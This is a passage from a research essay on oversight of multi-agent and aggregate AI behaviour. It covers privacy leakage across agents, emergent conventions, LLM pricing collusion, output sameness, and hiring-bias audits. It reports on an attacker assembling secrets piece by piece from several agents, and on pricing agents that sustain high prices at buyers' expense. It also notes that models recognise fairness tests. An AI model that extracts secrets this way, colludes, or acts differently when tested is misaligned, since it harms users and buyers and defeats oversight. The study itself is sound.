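In the last defence, the agents pooled their records of questions and answers and voted on each new request, which was refused if any agent voted against it. This stopped 86 to 90 percent of attacks and let 66 to 70 percent of legitimate requests succeed. Voting accounts for part of the improvement, since one agent voting several times on its own also stopped most attacks. With Qwen and Gemini, sharing records mainly helped by letting more legitimate requests through.

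The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask each agent, so the leakage should be near the most that good planning could achieve. A real attacker would have to work out the plan itself, but a stronger model than Qwen3-32B might word its questions less suspiciously. All the defences except ordinary reasoning relied on a list of sensitive combinations, and a real company might not have a complete one.

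To catch this kind of leak before the last piece goes out, someone has to see all the answers that one questioner has received from all the agents. That is hard if the agents belong to different companies or the questioner uses several accounts. A shared record of the answers also puts the pieces in one place, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the secrets themselves.

### A limit for each agent and a budget for all of them

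A company could instead limit how much each agent reveals. The usual measure is *mutual information*, written *I*(*O*; *S*), which is the average number of bits that an output *O* reveals about a secret *S*. It is zero if seeing the output doesn't change the odds of any value of the secret.

Suppose the secret is a single bit, whether a customer has a certain illness, and both answers are equally likely. One agent flips a fair coin and publishes only whether the coin and the secret match. Another agent publishes the result of the coin flip. Then

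*I*(*O*₁; *S*) = 0

*I*(*O*₂; *S*) = 0

*I*(*O*₁, *O*₂; *S*) = 1

This is the exclusive-or problem again. Even limiting each agent to revealing zero bits on its own doesn't limit what the agents reveal together.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of *N* agents, each of which has its own secret and passes its output to the next. If agent *i* reveals at most *ε*ᵢ bits about its own secret, they prove that the final output reveals at most

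2ᴺ⁻¹*ε*₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²*ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ

bits about all the secrets. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, this comes to 3.1 bits. But it is only an upper bound, and it seems far too high. If the agents' other inputs are independent of one another and of the secrets, processing a message can't make it reveal more about earlier secrets. Each agent then adds at most its own 0.1 bits, for a total of 0.5. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that leakage grew with the length of the chain in their experiments, but it would also grow under a plain sum. The coin example is more dangerous than a long chain because the two agents share something, the coin flip, that isn't in the first agent's output.

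*Differential privacy* deals with this by placing a stricter requirement on each answer. Take two versions of a database that differ only in one person's record. Any given answer must be almost as likely with one version as with the other:

Pr(answer | version 1) ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr(answer | version 2)

Agents meet this requirement by adding random noise to their answers. Each answer needs fresh noise that stays secret, so no agent can publish another agent's coin flip. The probabilities of successive answers then multiply, so their *ε* values add up.

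Suppose an insurer puts the chance that John has a certain illness at 1 percent. Ten answers with an *ε* of 0.1 each can multiply the odds by up to *e*¹, or 2.7, which raises the chance to at most 2.7 percent. Fifty such answers can multiply the odds by up to *e*⁵, or 148, which raises the chance to as much as 60 percent. The organisation therefore sets a total budget for the data, subtracts the *ε* of each answer and stops answering when the budget runs out.

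All the agents have to draw on the same privacy budget. If ten agents each had a budget of 1, the questioner could use 10 in total and multiply the odds by about 22,000. Whoever tracks the budget needs to know only how much each agent has used, which is much less than the full record of questions and answers that Patil and colleagues' agents shared. But differential privacy suits statistics about many people. If someone asks what one customer bought, enough noise to protect the customer would make the answer useless, so the agent might as well refuse.

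### A preference that appears in groups

Secrets leak only if someone collects the pieces, but bias can emerge in a group of agents without anyone intending it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025), using the *naming game*, a standard model of how people settle on a shared word. Each group was made up of 24 copies of one language model. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but their instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a group.

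The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. With every model, groups came to agree on a single letter, and all but the oldest took about 15 rounds of the whole group. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later found similar convergence in other models, though one small Qwen model reached agreement in only two of three runs.

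Since all the letters earn the same points, each should win equally often over many runs, but some won far more often than others. In a simpler version with only Q and M, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference when its memory was empty, even over thousands of trials. Yet for every model, groups favoured one of the two letters.

The researchers found that Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match, which favours neither Q nor M. The bias towards M appeared at the third choice, most clearly in agents that had failed twice. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose M 54.9 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 15.2 percent of the time, although an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 54.9 percent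 of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M was 50.8 percent at the first choice, 48.7 at the second and 56.3 at the third. Agents then met M more often in later rounds, which made them even more likely to choose it.

The bias did exist in the individual agent, but only when the agent had certain memories, so a tester who always starts with an empty memory will miss it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how a model responds to every possible memory and used the results to simulate whole groups. These simulations closely matched runs with the actual models. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are 1,365 possible memories, which is easy to test, but with ten words there are about 10 billion.

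Flint and colleagues used this method on pairs of socially sensitive words. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. GPT-4o had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", but 63 percent of the smallest groups in one comparison settled on "African". That share rose to 72, 98 and then 100 percent as the groups grew. A test on a small group can therefore understate the bias of a large one. The words are only labels in this game, so these results don't show that the same models would treat people unfairly.

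Watching one group isn't enough to find the bias either, because even an unbiased group that reaches agreement has to settle on something. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines how often such agreement reflects reasoning, bias or luck, and finds that luck matters less in larger groups. An overseer needs many runs to separate bias from luck. If groups choosing between two letters had no bias, 40 runs would split 27 to 13 or more unevenly only about 4 percent of the time. The company that operates the agents could do these runs before deployment if it knows which models will take part. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play together, the stronger model's convention takes over, so tests on copies of one model may not predict what a mixed group will do.

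A few agents can also overturn a convention by sticking to another one. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and which letter the group had already adopted. In a group of 48, 2 percent is a single agent. An operator who checked only that agent would see it repeat a permitted letter, which looks harmless unless the operator also knows what the rest of the group is doing.

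### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these conventions may not be spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that players should repeat a successful choice. The models may therefore be reproducing what they learned from research papers in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the experiment's code narrows an agent's options to the matching word after a success, which makes further matches more likely.

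The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models how many players were in the game, every answer was two. Repeating a successful letter works for two players, but in a group it could leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A model also can't work out which letter should win just from knowing the game. In some Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on one letter, the agents switched to the other without outside pressure, which a player simply following the textbook strategy wouldn't do.

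The objection weakens the claim that models invent conventions as people do. It applies less to the collective bias, because a rule that treats both letters alike can't explain why M wins more often. The origin of the behaviour also matters less to an overseer than whether tests on single agents would reveal it.

### Two sellers that never talk

Price-setting is a more costly example, because buyers pay the prices the agents set. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next round. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was an AI or suggested that they cooperate.

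Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, the point at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. The experiment's demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
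| The first charges 1.66, the second 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Both sellers do better at the high price, but each could gain for one round by undercutting the other. Economists therefore expect high prices to last only if each seller can expect its rival to retaliate against a price cut.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that it shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69 with the instructions about lower prices and were significantly higher with the instructions about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions about profitability, the average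 price was 1.79.

The agents' behaviour was consistent with mild retaliation. For every 1.00 that a competitor cut its price, an agent given the instructions about profitability lowered its own by about 0.10 in the next round, compared with only about 0.02 under the other instructions. To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers restarted old runs partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

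Someone who inspected one seller's agent would find little to object to. Its instructions are to make a profit, and its notes contain ordinary business caution. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Asking the model directly wouldn't reveal a problem either, since GPT-4 replied in a test conversation that it wouldn't help a seller collude.

The pattern also appears outside pricing. In an auction experiment by the same researchers, agents whose instructions stressed the benefits of low bids often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the auctioneer's expense. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that decided how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them. An observer who followed only one product could mistake this division for a company's decision to specialise.

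### How well high prices survive in mixed markets

Most of these experiments pair two identical agents, while real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions with an open DeepSeek model and repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. A patient agent is instructed to value future profits highly, while a short-sighted one gives most weight to the current round. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

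| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| A larger and a smaller model | +21% | not tested |
| Three patient agents | +36% | not tested |
| Four patient agents | +11% | not tested |
| Five patient agents | +3% | not tested |

Differences in patience and data reduced the markup, and with five sellers it almost disappeared. A difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. When a language model competed with an agent using a simpler learning algorithm, prices stayed within 8 percent of the competitive level.

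The word "fragility" in the title fits the DeepSeek results better than the GPT-5-mini results, where mismatched pairs still charged 36 and 42 percent too much. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two GPT-4 agents had different instructions. If more capable models keep prices high despite such differences, variety among sellers may offer less protection than the DeepSeek results suggest. But Keppo and colleagues ran each GPT-5-mini test only five times, and never with more than two sellers.

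In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker effect. With the instructions about profitability, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording of the instructions again affected prices, but competition between two language models doesn't always lead to high prices.

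The two studies differ on how well a warning works. An instruction to avoid collusion brought Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. In Garra's experiment, a warning only reduced the excess. Garra got better results by charging agents expected damages for high prices, which brought prices close to the competitive level, and by adding a third seller that set prices at random. A seller that profits from high prices has little reason to add a warning, and a regulator would struggle to check whether it had.

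### What a competition authority would have to see

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but not from arriving at high prices independently. A prosecutor therefore has little to find when two agents never communicate and their owners never asked for high prices. Fish and colleagues cite the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute because the businesses might not know what strategy their software had learned. Fish and colleagues add that every merchant involved could have acted in good faith.

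In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice signalled that ignorance won't be an excuse, telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But even a company that fully understood its own agent might not know whether the market price was too high, since that also depends on its competitors' agents.

Authorities can intervene more easily when sellers share information. Keppo and colleagues describe the Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Their experiment partly supports this approach. Limiting one agent's access to its rival's past prices cut the markup from 22 to 7 percent with the DeepSeek model, but with GPT-5-mini the markup was still 42 percent, down from 57. Where prices are public, as in many online shops, there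 may be no private data to restrict.

To detect the problem from outside, an authority or an online marketplace has to observe all the competing sellers' prices over time and estimate costs and demand. The researchers knew the competitive price because they had written the demand formula, but in a real market, high prices may simply reflect high costs. Field studies therefore have to rely on comparisons. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which Keppo and colleagues cite, found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. A check on any one station's software would have missed this, because the effect depended on what the station's competitors used.

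An authority with access to the agents could also test them. It could restart them from the same point in their history, cut one seller's price and see how the others respond, much as Fish and colleagues restarted their runs with different notes. Nobody can do that with human managers. But the test requires access to every competitor's agent, including its instructions and memory, which no single seller has.

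## Sets of outputs: sameness and unequal treatment

A single model that answers one person at a time can also cause harm that you can't see in any single answer. If thousands of students ask it for a metaphor about time, it may compare time to a river for nearly all of them. If employers use it to screen job applications, it may advance people with certain names slightly more often than equally qualified people with other names. Both faults are properties of the distribution of answers, and both can arise without the interaction between agents that produced the biased conventions in the naming game.

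As with the five identical café names, a grader who sees one output at a time can't find either fault. An overseer needs a sample of outputs and a baseline to compare it with, and even a very large sample can mislead if the baseline is poor.

### Fifty answers from each model

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each request 50 times.

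To measure how alike the answers were, they turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers with embeddings *x* and *y* is

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The average over all pairs of a model's 50 answers gives one score for the whole set.

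In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models gave the same answer, character for character. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and found only two main groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

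Grading answers one at a time might also contribute to sameness. Jiang and colleagues found that among answers people rated about equally good, scores from reward models and judge models matched people's ratings less well than usual. A developer who trains on such scores may teach a model to prefer one of several equally good answers, though the researchers didn't train any models to test this.

### Alike compared with what?

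In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the two groups. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket (some answers offered several metaphors). In answers from 43 of the original models, the figures were 90.2 percent for rivers and 3.3 percent for weaving.

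One idea dominated and many others appeared rarely, so the outputs had little variety. Still, the rare ideas show that the models can produce other metaphors without retraining. Time was also a convenient example of sameness, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one request will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The table shows how many pairs of each kind exceed the two thresholds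 Jiang and colleagues used.

| Pairs of answers | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, all answers | 81% | 61% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 54% | 20% |
| Different requests | not reported | 0.05% |

Similarities above 0.8 look more than a thousand times too common when measured against different requests, but they are two to three times too common when measured against different ideas, which is the fairer comparison.

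That comparison is also limited, because the answers with different ideas came from models too. It can't show whether people's answers would have been more varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a group of people might also choose it very often.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80 percent of its answers and to each of ten other things in 2 percent. Two of its answers then use the same comparison with probability 0.8² + 10 × 0.02², or 64 percent. Whether that is too often depends on the baseline:

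| Baseline | Chance that two answers match | The model's rate relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven comparisons are equally common | 9% | 7 times as high |
| Half of people choose the river, the rest spread evenly | 27.5% | 2.3 times as high |
| 80 percent of people choose the river, the rest spread evenly | 64% | the same |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. In the last row, they match human habits exactly, though someone might still want more variety from the model than from people.

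### Models beside people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, collected the human answers that this dispute lacked. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models and compared the models' answers with those volunteers had written to the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.857 for one model's repeated answers, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people.

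The fairest of these comparisons is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The human figure also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, since the similarity between people's answers to the same prompt was far above 0.11. But each prompt had only about three human answers, which were about a quarter as long as the models'. Cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for repeated answers from one model, but Davey and colleagues didn't run this check for different models.

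In their data, some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they wrote gibberish, and pieces of gibberish have little in common. An overseer who rewarded variety alone would favour such models, so overseers need to check each answer as well as the set.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 writing prompts with stories that people had posted on Reddit and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. They then compared a reference story with two candidates to see which had the closer plot. When the reference and one candidate were by people and the other candidate was by a model, an automatic method judged the human candidate's plot closer only 30.8 percent of the time. The method agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of a sample.

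A person's story was therefore usually more similar to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel think the leading models converge on an average plot. A reader can see the sameness only by reading several of these stories. Someone who read just one would see nothing unusual, and might find it more typical of human writing than most human stories.

The same problem may arise when models mark essays. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that corrections made up 56 percent of models' comments on student essays, compared with 25 percent of teachers'. A correction can be what an essay needs, but a class that gets mostly corrections gets fewer questions and fewer reactions from a reader.

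### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues concluded that lasting solutions would have to come from training. Their evidence was that a word-selection method designed to increase variety had left answers nearly as alike as before. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one failed method doesn't rule out others, and that there is no good evidence that this method increases variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, one of which told the model that it was "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". All five raised most of the measures of variety across 12 topics and 15 models. With the strongest versions, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that a language model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. They also didn't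 check whether the metaphors were still good.

D K and Hatzel had less success with stories. Neither telling models what to avoid nor raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice more random, did much to vary their plots. The two results may be compatible, since new imagery is probably easier to get from a model than new ideas. Users who want variety can also switch models, which produced more variety in Davey and colleagues' data than asking the same model again.

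### Applications that differ only in the name

Researchers can test for unequal treatment with a *paired audit*, in which they write two job applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races or sexes. Since the qualifications are the same, a fair employer should treat the two groups of names equally on average, which gives the test its baseline.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

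Gao and colleagues repeated this with 14 language models as the recruiters. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements and answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

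Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that training meant to remove bias has overcorrected.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a model advances 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of another, and an auditor compares *n* unrelated applications from each. By chance alone, the measured gap varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of about √(0.5/*n*). The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the real gap, and a false alarm in only 5 percent of audits where no gap exists. For that, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, so

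*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.02)² = 9,800

This is the number for each group, which makes 19,600 decisions in total.

Pairing reduces the number because both applications in a pair have the same qualifications. Only pairs with different decisions add to the random variation. For GPT-3.5, these were 5.8 percent of all pairs, so 0.058 replaces 0.5 in the formula:

*n* = 0.058 × (2.8 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The auditor now needs 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 decisions. Detecting a gap of half a percentage point, a quarter as large, would take 16 times as many pairs.

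An employer reviewing its own past decisions has no such pairs. With 500 real applicants from each group, it would have less than an even chance of detecting a gap smaller than about six points. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so even a clear gap might reflect those differences rather than unequal treatment.

### Why auditors get different answers

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no bias in five recent models, using 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

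They used only 12 job applicants, each presented under 40 different names. If most of the 12 were clearly good enough or clearly not, changing the name was unlikely to change the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the decisions harder by adding details about a real company and, in some tests, telling the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Models that had shown little bias with simpler prompts then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent, even though their instructions warned against bias.

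The models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the result was a tie every time. When later shown such a request and asked its purpose, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applicants' qualifications also varied, and still found no significant effect of race.

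Disguise makes the comparison harder to get right. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, new wording seemed to lower the scores of Black applicants relative to White ones by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

The choice of names also affects the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which using different signals for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

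An average can also hide a bias that affects only part of a group. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an audit of five models with about 361,000 invented résumés. On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored Black men 0.30 points below White men with the same qualifications, but scored Black women 0.16 points above White women. An auditor who pooled equal numbers of men and women would see a racial gap of only 0.07 points. At a pass mark of 80, the penalty for Black men would lower their chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

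Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If changing applicants' names turns 5 percent of rejections into acceptances and the same number of acceptances into rejections, the average gap is zero, even though the name decided the outcome for all those applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues found something similar in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which examined nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the praise and criticism sometimes did. In a simulated hiring process, these differences made decisions less stable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

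### Which decisions were wrong

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Without racial bias, the two numbers should be about equal, and a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. White-named applicants therefore gained about 510 decisions, but nobody can tell which of the 953 they were. When the model advanced only one applicant in a pair, the result also doesn't show whether it should have advanced both or neither.

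The same difficulty arises one level up, when investigators want to know which employers discriminate. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimated that 17 percent of employers discriminated by race. They calculated that if investigators sent ten applications to each job and wrongly accused fewer than 0.2 percent of the other jobs, they would identify only 7 to 10 percent of the discriminatory ones.

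An auditor can resubmit a real applicant's file to a language model under many other names, which nobody can do with a human recruiter who has already seen it. If the model advanced the file under 18 of 20 White-sounding names but only 9 of 20 Black-sounding ones, that would be good evidence of bias in this case. The test wouldn't show whether the applicant deserved an interview, and it could miss a bias that doesn't depend on the name. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from a college mentioned in the résumé.

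Reading the model's explanation doesn't help much either. Karvonen and Marks had models write out their reasoning before each decision. The reasons sounded neutral even when the decisions as a whole favoured one group, so a reviewer who read the explanation for a single rejection would find no sign that race had played a part.

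## When judging the whole beats adding up the parts

In several of the cases so far, an overseer who read the whole object found what separate checks had missed. But an overseer who reads everything and then gives one overall verdict may still judge poorly. Psychologists have tested this approach on people for decades, comparing *holistic judgment*, in which an expert considers all the information and reaches one verdict, with *mechanical combination*, in which a fixed formula combines separate ratings. Given the same information, the formula usually predicts better.

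### Experts against formulas

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Experts predicted how well each person would do, using test scores, interviews and other records. A formula predicted the same outcome, almost always from the same information or less. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula can seem more accurate than it is if researchers fit its weights to the same people whose outcomes it predicts. Both formula columns correct for this, the last one more strictly.

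| Outcome | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation of 0.44 is 57 percent higher than the experts' 0.28. The strictest correction removes the formula's lead for two of the outcomes but never puts the experts ahead. Before any correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated with achievement at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54.

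These experts knew the jobs and organisations well, but their main weakness seems to have been inconsistency. An expert may give more weight to past achievements for one candidate and to the interview for the next. Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that such adjustments add almost nothing to the accuracy of experts' predictions. Researchers can work out the average weights an expert uses, apply them to every candidate, and get better predictions than the expert's own.

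A rough calculation shows how much inconsistency can hurt an expert's predictions. Suppose an expert uses the formula's weights on average but adds a random error to each candidate's score. Errors with a standard deviation about 1.2 times that of the formula's scores would lower the correlation with performance from 0.44 to 0.28. If four such experts rated each candidate and their errors were independent, their average rating would correlate with performance at 0.38. With 13 experts, the correlation would reach 0.42. So the experts' disadvantage may come largely from having too few independent judgments. Some of the studies used panels, but people who discuss a candidate influence one another, so their errors aren't independent. Kuncel and colleagues think averaging separate ratings is the most promising way to improve expert judgment.

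Their results leave open whether the same would hold for many of the faults in AI systems. A higher test score and a higher interview rating each predict better job performance. That makes job performance an accumulating property, so a weighted sum suits it. The sum would fail if a high test score predicted good performance only in candidates who interviewed badly.

Nobody was gaming the formula either, at least not on the scale of rubric training. Applicants may prepare for a test, but no employer has them practice against the formula itself for hundreds of rounds.

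The formulas also relied on people to supply many of the ratings. In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) stress that a formula can include subjective impressions, such as an interviewer's, as long as the interviewer turns them into a number and the rule for combining them is fixed. The evidence is therefore against combining ratings in one's head, not against having an expert read or listen to something as a whole.

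### Choosing the better of two essays

*Comparative judgment* keeps the holistic reading but leaves the combining to a formula. A judge reads two pieces of work, such as essays, and chooses the better one without using a mark scheme. Each essay appears in many pairs, usually with different judges. A statistical model then finds the set of scores that best fits all the choices. In the usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, an essay with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability

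Pr(A beats B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

Two essays with equal scores each win half the time. An essay that is 1 point ahead wins 73 percent of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead wins 88 percent. Differences in severity between judges cancel out, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still choose the same winner.

Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, report that the reliability of comparative judgement ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in a review of 16 exercises. Reliability here estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the essays rather than chance. Markers usually achieve lower reliability when they score essays with a rubric.

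The highest reliability figures are probably too high. Some systems use the results so far to choose pairs that are close in quality, and this can inflate the measured reliability. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared two exercises on the same 150 English exam essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 when pairs were chosen this way and 0.72 when they were random. Yet the scores from random pairs better predicted the students' other English results.

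Kelly and colleagues find only weak evidence for supporters' claim that comparative judgment works because people are better at comparing things than at rating them in isolation. Supporters often quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgments are comparisons, but leave out his next point, that such judgments are "little better than ordinal". Louis Thurstone, who developed the original mathematics in the 1920s, applied it to things people can take in almost at once, such as samples of handwriting, but someone who compares two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second.

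Benton and Gallacher tested whether the comparison itself makes a difference. Seventeen examiners had already marked all 150 essays one at a time. For every choice a judge had made between two random essays, the researchers looked up one examiner's marks for the same pair and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then ran these artificial choices through the same statistical model. These scores predicted the students' other results about as well as the scores from real comparisons.

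The advantage of comparative judgment over a single marker therefore seems to come from having about 13 judgments of each essay and a model to combine them. Adjusting the marks for each examiner's severity removed almost half of the random pairs' advantage. Comparative judgment also took about as much time as having three examiners mark each essay, but predicted only as well as two.

This was one exam, and only about 125 students had other results to compare against, so each correlation could easily be off by 0.1. The judges were also experienced markers of that exam, so they may have had its mark scheme in mind when they compared essays. If holistic reading is faster than detailed marking, an exam board can get more judgments for the same money. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) cites research in which the combined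 quick, overall impressions of several markers were more reliable than one marker's detailed marking.

### Judge models and missing information

Language models can be inconsistent too, so itemized grading might help them as much as it helps people. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways for a judge model to decide whether a reference text fully supports an answer, partly supports it or doesn't support it. An answer that left out some of the reference's content counted as partly supported. The judge could assess the answer as a whole using a short rubric, split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference, split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered each one, or split both texts.

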